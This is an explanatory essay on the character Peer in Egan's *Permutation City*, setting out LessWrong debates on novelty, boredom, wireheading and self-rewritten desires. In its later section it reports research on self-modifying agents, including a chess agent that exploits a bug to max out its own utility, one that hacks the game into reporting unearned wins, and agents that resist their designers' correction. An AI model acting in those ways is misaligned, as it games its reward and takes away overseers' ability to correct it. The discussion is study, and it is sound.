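# Peer's Table Legs in Greg Egan's Permutation City: Rewritten Desires and Trivial Satisfaction

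## What Peer does in the novel

Peer is a supporting character in *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), a science fiction novel about people who live on as computer simulations after their bodies die. He has software that can change what he enjoys and what he wants, and at one point it has given him a passion for woodwork. He stands at a lathe next to a warehouse that holds 162,329 table legs, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. In *Complex Novelty*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quoted the passage, which is barely a paragraph long, and called it horrifying. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong have argued since then over what, if anything, is wrong with Peer's life. Much of the answer depends on details that the quotation leaves out, such as who set the software up and how long Peer expects to go on carving.

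### Copies and the slums

In the novel, a Copy is a conscious computer simulation of a person, which a clinic makes from a scan of their brain and body. The software models a Copy's neurons in great detail but uses shortcuts elsewhere. The taste of toast, for instance, comes from a patchwork of rough rules rather than simulated molecules. Nearly everyone who becomes a Copy is very old or terminally ill. About fifteen per cent of them decide, usually within hours of waking, that they can't face living this way and "bale out", the novel's term for shutting oneself down.

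Peer lives in the slums, among the poorer Copies. Even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than flesh-and-blood people. The poorer ones buy time on whichever public machines are cheapest at the moment, and run thirty, sixty or more times slower. At that speed a Copy can't hold down a job or keep up with anyone outside, and lives on the income from a trust fund.

A Copy's mind is software, so the Copy can edit it. Peer makes many of these edits through his exoself, a program with no mind of its own that can adjust any part of his simulated brain and body according to instructions he has given it. It can hold a mood steady, suppress an appetite or replace one interest with another.

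Some Copies embrace their isolation and follow Solipsist Nation, a philosophy of making their own worlds on their own terms and disregarding the world outside. (Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind is certain to exist.) The playwright Daniel Lebesgue, who founded the philosophy, wanted to take whatever people revere as essentially human and grind it to dust, and Peer takes this aim more literally than most.

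### How David Hawthorne became Peer

According to Chapter 11, Peer was once David Hawthorne, a senior executive at a large European marketing firm and a rock climber who scorned safety equipment. Hawthorne died in a sixty-metre fall, and the coroner returned an open finding. Peer can't settle whether it was suicide, because he was scanned four years before the fall and has no memory of the years between. Hawthorne died before he got rich, and within a week of real time his Copy went from a lavish virtual apartment to the "Bunker", the cheapest state in which a Copy can stay conscious, with sight and hearing but no simulated body. He was about to bale out when a computer artist named Kate called on behalf of a slum-dwellers' committee. She was already a convinced follower of Solipsist Nation, and she later became his lover.

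Kate showed Peer how people lived in the slums, and for three weeks of his own time (almost four years outside) it worked. Then he caught up with the news and found himself crying in front of the screen. He told Kate that the outside was still the only world that mattered and that everything around him was fiction.

Kate offered Hawthorne a program that would search his simulated brain for the misgivings that tied him to the old world. It would then alter the strengths of his neural connections by trial and error, running and discarding a few billion stripped-down versions of his brain, until it found the smallest change that removed those misgivings. Kate had tried it on herself out of curiosity, and it had found nothing to change. Hawthorne called it a do-it-yourself lobotomy. They argued for hours about the difference between coming to accept a situation and imposing acceptance on oneself,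 and then he went ahead. Afterwards he felt he had to mark the change with a new name, and picked Peer more or less at random.

This first rewrite arguably matters more than his later woodworking. When he agreed to it, he still believed that the outside world was the real one. Afterwards he no longer believed this, and he went on editing himself. He removed jealousies, vanities and a tendency to depression and guilt. He learned to change enthusiasms within days, from Sumerian archaeology to elaborate cooking to karate. Certain values and tastes survived these changes, as did his will to live.

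Peer once asked himself whether the few things about him that had stayed constant, plus a more or less unbroken thread of memory, were enough to make him still David Hawthorne, or whether Hawthorne had died somewhere along the way. According to the narration, there is no answer. The most anyone can say is that someone exists who believes he was once Hawthorne, and Peer consciously decides to let that be enough. This is an odd way to settle the question, because Peer can adjust whether an answer satisfies him.

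### The skyscraper

Peer first appears in chapter 5, set in November 2050, when he has been a Copy for twelve years of real time. He experienced only three weeks during about the first four years, and he runs at a thirtieth of normal speed at best, so he has lived through at most four subjective months as a Copy.

Peer is climbing down the mirrored wall of a skyscraper that goes on forever in both directions. Before starting, he removed any need or desire for food, drink, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery, and programmed his exoself to keep it that way. A minute's rest fully restores his energy. The descent is the purest joy he can imagine. Egan calls him "a happy Sisyphus", after the king in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for eternity, and whom philosophers have also tried to imagine happy.

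Peer climbs down a wall with false memories of a descent that has no beginning. When Kate interrupts him, he sees from a display that he has spent seven subjective minutes on the wall. He had computed the memories in advance, which took far less time than living through the events would have. Throughout the descent he also keeps his memories from before it, so he knows who he is and that he arranged the experience.

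Kate has called because a weather-control project bought up the world's spare computing power, and Peer did not run for more than ten hours of real time. Unbothered, he tells her that one computation a year would be enough, because a Copy doesn't feel the gaps. To show that he is no longer human, he reaches into his chest and pulls out his beating heart, having walled off the pain so that it has no emotional effect. Kate is unimpressed and says that he has planted a few false memories and thinks he has already lived for ever, whereas she wants real immortality.

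She has a plan for getting it. Paul Durham is selling rich Copies places in a private simulated city. He believes that the right kind of simulated world will continue even after its computer stops running it, and in the novel he turns out to be right. The city's architect, Malcolm Carter, is willing to hide Kate and Peer inside it by spreading the calculations that run them across countless small inefficiencies in the city's software. They will be able to watch the legitimate inhabitants but never affect them. They will go as clones, leaving one Peer and one Kate behind in the slums. The idea of a second self frightens Peer, who has always been the only witness to everything he has tried. He opens a menu of mental settings, presses an icon labelled "clarity", and agrees.

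Peer has second thoughts in chapter 11, where he complains that there is little dignity in stowing away. Kate points out that he could choose not to care. He refuses, saying "Equanimity is death." When she brings up the skyscraper, he replies that he confined the editing to that one setting and that he still has goals and desires when he comes out. At this stage, he distinguishes between clearing away distractions for an afternoon and making himself content with whatever happens.

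### The workshop

By chapter 24, the stowaways have been in the City for about seven thousand years. Egan heads the chapter "(Rut City)", which can be spelled with letters from the book's title and seems to be a dig at Peer.

Peer is turning a table leg when he notices a message from Kate on the noticeboard, the only part of the workshop she can reach while he is working. She begs him to meet her in the City. He looks away. His favourite timber is sugar pine, and he has made the trees himself. He modelled one example of each type of plant cell down to its atoms, then reduced its behaviour to rules simple enough to compute for tens of thousands of trees. Building the whole plantation atom by atom would have been more elegant, but he would have had to slow himself down so much that he left Kate behind.

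The chapter doesn't give the time Peer takes to make a leg. At one an hour, without rest, the 162,329 legs he has finished would have taken about eighteen and a half years, and the remaining 37,671 would take a little over four more. Peer mentions that his pursuits last fifty or a hundred years. If he has been at the lathe for fifty, each leg has taken him a little under three hours on average.

Woodwork is the latest of Peer's vocations, the consuming interests that his exoself gives him for a time. Just before it, he read all the higher mathematics texts in the central library and contributed several important new results to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. No mathematician in the City will ever hear of them, and he doesn't mind. Before that, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas in three languages and staged most of them with puppets as both cast and audience. Before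 the operas, he spent sixty-seven years studying the structure and biochemistry of the human brain, until he had grasped the nature of consciousness "to his own satisfaction". He has so much control over his own satisfaction that this may not mean he understood it.

Peer will not carve table legs forever. His vocation changes at random intervals, and the next change is statistically overdue. He most looks forward to finishing his 200,000th leg, but he knows he will probably abandon the workshop before then, and this doesn't seem to trouble him.

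Peer isn't wholly absorbed in the work, either. Kate is one of the few interests he has fixed in place, and he hasn't seen her for almost ten years, so he rereads the message, takes off his dustcoat and goes. They argue while falling through the sky above the City. She says that he takes pleasure in work that would bore the stupidest factory robot. She accepts that he needs "prosthetic interests" to pass the time, but thinks he could set the parameters more carefully. Peer replies that no absurdity lasts more than a century or so, and that if he narrowed the range he would soon start repeating himself. Kate says he'll repeat himself anyway. He denies it, saying there is always some new art form, field of study or obsession to synthesise. He had once offered as proof that, at worst, he could contemplate the number one for a hundred years, then the number two, and so on, expanding his mind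 whenever the numbers outgrew it. He insists that this was a joke about the worst case and never a plan, but Kate thinks he might as well do it.

Kate then asks why he can't let himself grow bored with things and move on. Peer finds the idea quaint. Kate drifts between her art and watching the City's inhabitants, with a decade or two of aimless depression in between. Because she could switch the depression off, he says, her unhappiness is as deliberate and arbitrary as anything he imposes on himself. She has no answer. His point is fair, but it shows only that Kate has chosen her life too, not that he has chosen as well as she has.

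Peer seems a little less content with carpentry in the rest of the chapter. Kate takes him to spy on a town meeting, where the Elysians, the City's legitimate inhabitants, are debating whether to contact an intelligent species that has evolved inside one of their simulations. Peer grumbles that he could be making table legs. Kate reminds him that he could choose to be glad he is there, but he only stops talking. Despite himself, he feels a twinge of interest in the politics, and later he daydreams about the sound of sandpaper. He also notices that his memory is nearly full. He has been writing software to deal with this, but making table legs keeps distracting him. When the meeting ends, he asks Kate back to the workshop to be happy for no reason. She fades away, and he is briefly disappointed.

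### Becoming many

Peer's way of life depends on the City continuing to grow. He reflects in chapter 24 that immortality would be meaningless in a machine with a finite number of possible states, since sooner or later he would have been everything he could be. His small share of the City grows as the City expands.

In chapter 31 the growth stops. The Elysians have vanished, and Kate fears they abandoned the City because they discovered the stowaways. She and Peer progressively slow themselves down to see whether anyone returns, but nobody does in more than a hundred trillion years on the City's clock. The system that runs them is now finite, which makes them mortal again. Peer opens the menu of mental settings and presses "clarity", as he did on the day he agreed to come.

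Peer proposes to Kate that they leave and launch a universe of their own. She says she can't live as he does, rewiring herself and imposing happiness; she wants to be among people. He offers to become those people, a thousand or a million of them. He says he is already "an endless series of people", each happy for private reasons and joined only by the faintest thread of memory, and he asks why they should take turns when they could all live at once and keep her company. Kate objects that he remembers himself and believes he is one person, so he isn't pretending to be one. He answers that he no longer believes it. She tells him that he is describing dying, and that the people who come after won't be him in any way. He replies that they will be happy from time to time, and since that is all that defines him now, they will be him when they are happy.

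The chapter ends on that line. Egan shows Peer's decision and Kate's protest but never the change itself, and Peer doesn't appear in the final chapter or the epilogue.

Neither Peer nor Kate has a very good account of what makes Peer the same person. Peer's account is too broad, because if being happy for some strange private reason is enough to be Peer, then a stranger who has never had any connection with him qualifies. Kate appeals to memory and belief, which was roughly Peer's own position in chapter 11. But if Peer is one person because he believes he is, then he came to an end when he stopped believing it, before he had created anybody.

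In *Attempting Immortality*, an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, Farnell (2000) agrees with Kate. Farnell argues that by opting for a collective existence, Peer crosses the line between radical self-transformation and death, and gives up any illusion that Hawthorne achieved immortality. The image of a line comes from a different scene. In chapter 32, Durham wants to die, then adjusts his own mind and beams like a child. His companion Maria wonders whether he has healed himself or has died and left someone new with his memories. Durham promises to explain in the next life. The novel gives Maria no answer, but Farnell gives a firm one for both Durham and Peer. That answer is plausible for Peer's last step, because even the slight continuity that memory provides would presumably end.

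Farnell also argues, less convincingly, that the vocations are an attempt to fill a void opened by immortality, and that the attempt is futile because Peer must eventually come full circle. But it is Kate who predicts that he will come full circle, and Peer immediately disputes it. The article cites the "abyss of immortality" as the source of the void, but in the novel the phrase appears when Peer is wondering whether Kate ever got over the shock of living for ever. Peer shows no sign of feeling a void himself, although this is weak evidence because he could have had his exoself remove the feeling.

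## Novelty and learning: Yudkowsky's case against the table legs

Fun Theory is a series of posts that Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 and January 2009 on what would make a very long and very free life worth living. He presented it as a reply to Egan, listing the ways the novel's uploaded civilisations fail at fun. In *Complex Novelty* he wrote that if Peer's life were all the future had to offer, he wasn't sure he could bring himself to try for it. He thought this might help explain why people don't sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later.

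The post makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that carving the same thing over and over is a bad way to live, because it teaches the carver nothing. The second is that nobody would ever have to live like that, because there will always be something better to do. Either could be true without the other. If there were nothing left worth learning, carving table legs might still be a bad way to live, even though it would be unavoidable.

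### What the next leg teaches

Yudkowsky could see himself carving one table leg, if he could learn something non-obvious from it. But he argues that Peer learns nothing from the 162,329th that he hadn't learned from the other 162,328, and that a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time. The idea seems to be that ten years at the lathe would leave Peer's mind almost unchanged except for a higher count, so those years would add very little to his life. Yudkowsky presumably doesn't mean that the time would feel short to Peer.

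The quotation makes Peer look a bit worse than he is, because it leaves out the work he put into simulating his trees. He must have learned a lot from that research, but he only had to do it once, and he has carved many table legs since.

Several readers replied that Peer could keep learning from the carving itself. One imagined a woodworker with a complete theory of table legs who finds something crawling in the 89,402nd piece of wood and has to rethink everything. This could happen with real wood, but Peer's wood comes from a simulation whose rules he wrote, so nothing is likely to be crawling in it unless he put it there. He might still be surprised, since simple rules can have consequences that nobody foresaw.

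Another reader made a similar point with probability theory. Suppose wood sometimes splits on the lathe, and the carver thinks the chance is either 10% or 30%, with both equally likely. He then gives the next piece a 20% chance of splitting. After one split, the higher figure looks three times as likely as the lower one, and his estimate rises to 25%. In general, if he gives an event probability p, and the chances he considers possible have variance V (a measure of how widely they spread around p), then seeing the event raises its probability to p + V/p. Here V is 0.01, which gives 0.2 + 0.01/0.2 = 0.25. As long as V isn't zero, he will learn something from one more piece of wood.

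This is correct, but V shrinks quickly. If a carver starts with no idea of the rate, and a fifth of the first 162,328 pieces split, then one more split raises his estimate from 20% to about 20.0005%. So Peer does learn something from the next leg, but too little to be much of a defence. Someone pointed out in reply that a digital mind with fixed memory would eventually be unable to record the change.

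Another suggestion was that a carver could pursue perfection. Even after making many legs that look perfect, he can't be certain that his technique is perfect, so he could keep testing it forever. This describes some real craftsmen fairly well, but it doesn't fit Peer, whose ambition is to reach 200,000 legs, not to make a better one.

### Whether anything better is left

Yudkowsky reads the workshop as the end of a decline. On his account, Peer has done a little group theory, written a few operas and solved the mystery of consciousness, and now makes table legs because nothing better is left. One reader objected that the exoself picks tasks at random, and that the legs happened to come after some harder ones. The novel supports this reader, including in the passage Yudkowsky quoted.

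Yudkowsky's reading still has some merit. As Peer's argument with Kate showed, he leaves room for things like table legs because he thinks the better pursuits alone wouldn't last. That is a claim about the size of what Yudkowsky calls Fun Space, meaning all the activities that a given kind of mind could find worth doing.

Yudkowsky begins with a reason to think that Fun Space might run out. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn a lot from solving one. They learn that a long sequence of turns can swap a few pieces without disturbing the rest, and that they can treat such a sequence as a single move. They also learn about parity, which explains why no sequence of turns can swap just two pieces. A second scrambled cube is still fun, but less so, and larger cubes probably teach little that is as fundamental. Yudkowsky concludes that learning uses up fun, because a deep insight makes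 many later problems easy.

If this were the whole story, clever people would have less fun than stupid ones, because they learn faster. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer should make himself so stupid that every table leg is an exciting new challenge. But people seem to have many more ways of having fun than chimpanzees do. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but it can't understand the cube at all. Fun for a mind lies somewhere between what is trivial for it and what is impossible. As you learn, some problems become too easy to be interesting, and some impossible ones become merely very hard. For instance, inventing group theory is easier if you have already solved the cube.

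Yudkowsky then considers how Fun Space grows with the size of a mind, N. The number of problems a mind can represent grows as 2^N, but only a small part of them would be fun, so he supposes for the sake of argument that Fun Space grows far more slowly, perhaps as N squared. Doubling N from 100 to 200 would then increase Fun Space from 10,000 to 40,000, while the number of problems would rise from about 1.27 × 10^30 to about 1.6 × 10^60. Even at the slower rate, he thinks, a mind could not bear to stay the same size for anywhere near long enough to have all the fun available to it.

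These numbers only illustrate the idea. Yudkowsky doesn't explain what N counts, or why Fun Space should keep growing instead of levelling off. An immortal would eventually exhaust a Fun Space of any fixed size. If Peer spent a century on each of 10,000 pursuits, he would finish in a million years, and he has already been in the City for about seven thousand years. So the argument works only if minds keep growing and larger minds can have insights that smaller ones can't.

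Yudkowsky believes they would. He remarks that Egan seems to believe the reverse, that humans can understand anything understandable, and that this explains a lot. This may be their deepest disagreement. If Egan is right, a larger mind can work faster and remember more, but it has no deeper kind of lesson to learn. One reader of the post took Egan's side and guessed that new classes of problem might run out within a couple of million years, but later reconsidered because a digital mind could perhaps add new modules for new kinds of problem.

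### The Busy Beaver numbers

Peer's joke about contemplating the whole numbers in turn shows that an endless supply of new things is easy to find. This one isn't very appealing, because once you know how to get from one number to the next, you know what is coming. Yudkowsky wanted an endless series whose later items don't follow from any rule you could learn from the earlier ones, and he found a candidate in the theory of computation.

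A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A machine with more states has a longer table. Some machines eventually halt and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the largest number of steps that any N-state machine starting on a blank tape takes before halting.

No program can work out BB(N) for every N. If one could, you would be able to tell whether any machine halts by running it for BB(N) steps. If it was still going after that, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a machine halts. So any fixed method that never gives a wrong answer must fail to find infinitely many Busy Beaver numbers. If it missed only finitely many, you could add those as a list and have a complete program. Someone working up through the numbers would therefore exhaust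 any fixed set of techniques.

Yudkowsky says, more loosely, that the numbers grow faster than any compact description you can imagine, which suggests to him that each new record-holding machine does something new and interesting. Given infinite time, a mind would come across the record-holder for every N, but it could never be certain that it had.

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, mathematicians had proved only the first four Busy Beaver values (1, 6, 21 and 107), and he gave the fifth as "believed" to be 47,176,870. Volunteers working together online proved that value in 2024. The bbchallenge Collaboration (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, using software that checks every step of the proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another language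 for checked proofs, in July 2026, and the AI model Claude did much of the work.

The sixth value is still unknown. Yudkowsky gave a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10^2879, from a machine discovered in December 2007. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the current record as more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, set in June 2025 by a contributor called mxdys. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. The record is read from the right. A tower of about eight tens gives the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. Even the 2022 record, which is tiny by comparison, has more digits than the universe has atoms (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

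On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. Deciding whether it halts requires solving a problem that resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and, for odd numbers, tripling and adding one. This fits Yudkowsky's argument quite well, since the step from five states to six brought in a new kind of difficulty. The search also supports what he wrote about the Rubik's Cube, because one idea solved many problems at once. When mxdys tried a new method on 1,534 undecided machines, it settled 113 of them on the first run.

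Yudkowsky calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive. He is wary of reasoning loosely from results like Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He also concedes that nobody could carry out the search unless reality worked as it does in Egan's novels. Reality does work that way for Peer, who can expect unlimited computing power until the City stops growing in chapter 31, so the argument perhaps applies better to him than to any real person.

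He also anticipates the complaint that studying slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time doesn't sound like much of an adventure. A reader took this further, arguing that once minds can copy insights from one another, only what is new to everybody will feel like a discovery, and there may not be enough natural problems for everyone. People would then have to resort to arbitrary mathematical problems, and solving the nth of those, the reader said, is no better than turning the nth table leg. This seems right as far as it goes, since you may not care about the next answer even though the mathematics guarantees that you can't always predict it.

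### Boredom

A mind might also live in an endless Fun Space and have no wish to explore it. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities that matter most for the value of the future. He wants novelty in what people do with their days, but he doesn't think all repetition should bore them. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when they see new evidence. Playing one level of a video game for ever ought to be boring, even if the colours of the pixels change slightly each time, because there is nothing left to learn from it.

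An intelligent agent has to try new things to find out what works, but this doesn't mean it will eventually get bored. A simple example is an agent that only wants coins and has two levers to pull. It knows that the left lever pays 6 coins on every pull. The right lever also pays a fixed amount, which the agent considers equally likely to be 2 or 8 coins.

With a single pull, the agent should choose the left lever, since its 6 coins are more than the right lever's average of 5. With 100 pulls, it should try the right lever once. Half the time it will find 8 coins and stay, and half the time it will find 2 and go back to 6, so the other 99 pulls are worth 7 each on average. That makes 5 + 99 × 7 = 698 coins, against 600 if it always pulls the left lever. After that one try, it has nothing more to learn, and it will pull the better lever for as long as it exists.

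A person would get sick of this and walk away, even knowing that leaving would cost them coins. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave people boredom because exploring was useful, and that they now want novelty for its own sake. Later in January 2009, he used boredom to argue that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single part could ruin the whole. He wrote that a mind with nearly every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

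One reader disagreed, arguing that efficient explorers do behave as if bored while most of their options are untested. That is true, and an agent with a million untried levers might look restless for a very long time. If the rewards kept changing, it might always have to keep checking. But it would explore only as long as exploring helped it gain more reward, and it would never mind the repetition.

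Another reader asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, because plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema.

Peer doesn't get bored with a vocation while he has it, and he relies on his exoself to move him to the next one. Over a few thousand years he gets plenty of novelty, so he isn't the mind that replays one experience for ever. But Yudkowsky wants a steady trickle of novelty, and Peer can wait fifty or a hundred years for the next change. It is hard to defend an exact limit on how long a wait is too long, and one commenter suggested that a good theory of fun would allow for creatures somewhat less easily bored than people. Peer would probably still fall outside any range a human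 reader chose.

### PeerInfinity's defence of random choice

PeerInfinity, a commenter who took the name from the character, thinks Peer's random vocations make sense given what Peer believes. On this reading, Peer thinks an experience is worthless if someone has already had exactly the same one. Because he has unlimited time, he can choose at random and still get round to everything eventually. PeerInfinity admits that this would be a poor strategy for anyone with limited time, and doesn't share the belief about repetition, because a pleasure is just as real the second time.

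If Fun Space is finite, the reasoning works. With 10,000 equally likely pursuits, Peer would need about 98,000 random draws on average to try them all. At a century each, this would take nearly ten million years, compared with one million if he worked down a list, but someone with unlimited time can finish either way.

However, the rule against exact repetition excludes almost nothing. Peer's mind is never in quite the same state twice while he carves, if only because he remembers one more leg, so the 162,329th leg counts as new. A video game with slightly different pixels would also count as new. PeerInfinity and Yudkowsky disagree about when two experiences count as the same, and Yudkowsky's view is closer to how people ordinarily judge their own lives, since someone who had spent fifty years turning table legs would not feel that they had done 162,329 different things.

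The defence also depends on Peer being able to explore everything. If Fun Space grows faster than he can explore it, as Yudkowsky expects, he will never reach most of it, whether he chooses at random or not. Which parts he picks then matters a great deal, and fifty years of table legs will have taken the place of something better.

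## Wireheading and the rewriting of desires

Even if Peer's vocations had enough novelty to satisfy Yudkowsky, he would enjoy them only because software had made him do so. This resembles wireheading, which means producing pleasure or reward directly, without the events it normally tracks. But Peer does something different, and some of the usual complaints about wireheading don't apply to him.

### Three ways to satisfy a climber

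Suppose a woman longs to climb Everest but will never be able to. A surgeon could wirehead her by running a wire into her brain to produce the joy she would have felt at the summit. She would feel wonderful, but she wouldn't have climbed the mountain, and she might well know it.

The surgeon could instead connect her to an experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). She would float in a tank while the machine gave her every sensation of the climb, and she would believe she was on the mountain. Or the surgeon could rewrite her desires so she stopped caring about Everest and longed to grow tomatoes. If she then grew tomatoes, she would have no false beliefs, and her pleasure would come from getting what she wanted.

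Peer in his workshop resembles the tomato grower. He wants to carve table legs, he carves them, and he is right about how many he has made. The legs are data, but he knows that because he made the trees himself. The exoself has presumably turned up his pleasure in carving as well as his desire to do it, but he still has to carve to get the pleasure, while a wirehead would get it without carving anything.

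The skyscraper is a more mixed case, because Peer's false memories of the descent make his situation partly like being in Nozick's experience machine. But he still knows he arranged the experience, while Nozick's customers forget they are in a tank.

Nozick thought people would refuse the machine because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Free to Optimize*, which asks whether a superintelligence could pretend that it won't rescue people and then rescue them anyway. Even if the deception worked, he says, people are allowed to have preferences about the world outside their heads. This is a good objection to living in a tank, but it is weaker against Peer, because his table legs exist in the only world he now cares about.

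### "You might as well"

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky argues that if Peer is going to modify himself to find table legs fascinating, he "might as well" modify himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe, or to lie on a pillow as a limbless, eyeless blob having fantastic orgasms. The argument depends on the unstated premise that once you can set your desires at will, it no longer matters what you desire. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this himself, but he seems to think Peer is committed to it.

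Anyone who thinks that only satisfaction counts must accept that Peer's life of making table legs is no better than the life of an equally contented blob. One commenter accepted this and saw nothing wrong with either life. His one reservation was that neither Peer nor the blob does anything about threats to their existence, so he thought the most sensible choice would be to wire yourself to enjoy preserving life. But he thereby concedes that some desires are better to have than others, even for someone who can choose any of them.

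Peer also has grounds for preferring some edits to others. His interest in Kate is fixed, and he can stop work and meet her as a carver but not as an eyeless blob. As long as an edit leaves some of his values unchanged, he can use them to compare the edits open to him. The premise would hold only for someone with no fixed values, who would have no reason to edit themselves in the first place.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Elsewhere in the Fun Theory series, Yudkowsky considers people who look for whatever is easy or happens often and attach happy emotions to it. He thinks they have given up on living well and are only maximising happiness, so they might as well replace their brains with pleasure centres. This seems right, because if you choose your desires by how easily you can satisfy them, the best choice is to want to lie on a pillow. But Peer's exoself picks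 his desires at random rather than for ease, and it has picked group theory as well as table legs.

In the comments, a reader asked how fun differs from wireheading if it has no effect on the external world. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who keeps looking for something external to affect will eventually reach the borders of reality, so people need to be able to take joy in what is internal. Wireheading is internal too, but he said it is bad because it lacks challenge, novelty, emotion and other people, not because it is internal.

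By these standards, carving is better than wireheading, but not hugely better. It involves a little challenge and not much novelty, and Peer does it alone. But Yudkowsky's answer means he can't criticise Peer merely for living in a private world.

A commenter then pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't addressed whether someone who had modified themselves never to get bored would still need fun. They probably wouldn't feel the need. The things listed as missing from wireheading are things people want now, and someone who has edited out the wish for challenge won't miss it. Whether they have lost anything depends on whether you judge by their values before or after the edit.

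### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky answers that the person should judge the edit by the values they have before it, and he uses Gandhi as an example. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to create, sets out the reasoning. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi expects that if he takes it, he will act on that desire and more people will be dead. He regards this as bad now, so he refuses, even though he would be pleased with the result after taking the pill.

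Gandhi might still take the pill in some circumstances. A LessWrong user called erratio asked whether anything could persuade him, and suggested a case where he is the only person able to kill a researcher who is about to complete a dangerous AI. His present values might favour the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die, but they wouldn't if his concern is never to kill anyone himself.

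In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) gave a mathematical analysis of artificial agents that can change their own goals. Each agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent they call hedonistic scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. A realistic agent foresees how a change would alter its later behaviour, and scores the results by the utility function it has now. An ignorant agent also uses its present function, but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change what it does. It has no preference about whether to change itself, and could damage itself by accident.

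Their example is an agent rewarded for playing chess well. It discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens. Each step into the future is discounted by a further factor of γ, so a perfect future is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Good chess can't score higher, so a hedonistic agent can do no better than use the bug. After that, it doesn't matter how the agent plays, as long as nobody changes it back. A realistic agent sees that its altered self would have no reason to win, so it leaves its utility function alone.

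Everitt and colleagues proved in general that a realistic agent will keep acting as well as possible by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent won't rewrite its goals if it only modifies itself for a definite gain. The later proof also covers agents that might change themselves when the change makes no difference to their score.

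The proof is about rewriting desires, not wireheading, which in the paper means tampering with the rewards or evidence that come from the environment. A realistic agent that wants a high reward might still keep that goal and hack the chess program to report wins the agent hadn't earned.

### Would Peer's old values approve?

Suppose Peer is deciding whether to rewrite his desires and spend a year carving instead of doing mathematics. He now values the year of mathematics at 10 and the year of carving at 0, but after the rewrite he would value the carving at 100. If he scores each future by the values he would have in it, he chooses the rewrite, because 100 is more than 10. If he scores them by his present values, carving is worth 0 and mathematics 10, so he refuses.

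But Peer may already value being absorbed in something, whatever it is. Suppose a year of absorption is worth 15 to him, and mathematics has gone stale, so another year of it would be worth 10 and wouldn't absorb him. A year of absorbed carving is then worth 15 by his present values, and he can endorse the rewrite without appealing to how he will feel afterwards. This seems a fair description of Peer, who arranged for the exoself to keep giving him new interests.

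But the same numbers can be used to argue against carving table legs. If the exoself can make Peer love carving, it can presumably make him love mathematics again, and an absorbed year of mathematics would be worth 10 + 15 = 25. Valuing absorption gives him a good reason to edit himself, but no particular reason to choose carving. This fits Kate's advice that he should set the parameters more carefully. Peer could reply that he also values variety, or that the mathematics would eventually run out, which leads back to the argument about the size of Fun Space.

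The program that turned David Hawthorne into Peer is a harder case, because Peer's approval of his vocations rests on values that came partly from that edit. Hawthorne's decision resembles Gandhi taking the pill, except that Gandhi's pill would lead to people's deaths. Hawthorne ran so slowly that he could do almost nothing for the outside world, whether or not he cared about it. Judged by his old values, the edit did the outside world very little harm and spared him a great deal of misery.

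This may still be incomplete, because people can want to keep caring about things they can't affect. Someone whose child has died might refuse a pill that would end their grief. Hawthorne probably felt something like this when he argued against the program, though he eventually used it.

Judging by present values is also a problem because those values may be bad. A murderer who enjoys killing would refuse a pill that turned him into Gandhi, for the same reason Gandhi refuses his. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that machines pose an equivalent problem, since a realistic agent given the wrong goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. So even if Hawthorne's old values had clearly condemned the edit, it wouldn't follow that he was better off keeping them.

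### The future self as another person

One commenter on *Complex Novelty* wrote that any argument for wireheading of the form "but then I wouldn't care" works equally well for shooting yourself in the head, since you wouldn't care afterwards either. The commenter also treated your future self as a separate person, since you make the judgement and your future self has the experience, just as when you judge what somebody else does. On this view, if you should object to somebody else shooting themselves, you should object at least as strongly to your future self doing so.

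The comparison with suicide shows that not minding a change afterwards isn't enough to justify it. It is less informative about Peer because, unlike the dead, he has decades of satisfaction that count in the change's favour.

Treating a future self as somebody else also creates a problem for critics of rewriting. It would clearly be wrong to turn a neighbour into a contented carver without his consent, but that is largely because of the missing consent, and Peer has given his. If the carver really is a separate person, it is also hard to see what he could complain about, since he is enjoying himself and wouldn't exist without the edit. The earlier Peer has a better complaint, because his projects come to an end, but he agreed to the edit.

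Another commenter was most disturbed that Peer had altered his utility function to make himself want to carve table legs. The carving itself bothered this reader less, because plenty of people enjoy woodwork and a utopia where nobody whittled would be missing something. The commenter added that, given infinite time, everyone would probably spend a lot of it on things that weren't new.

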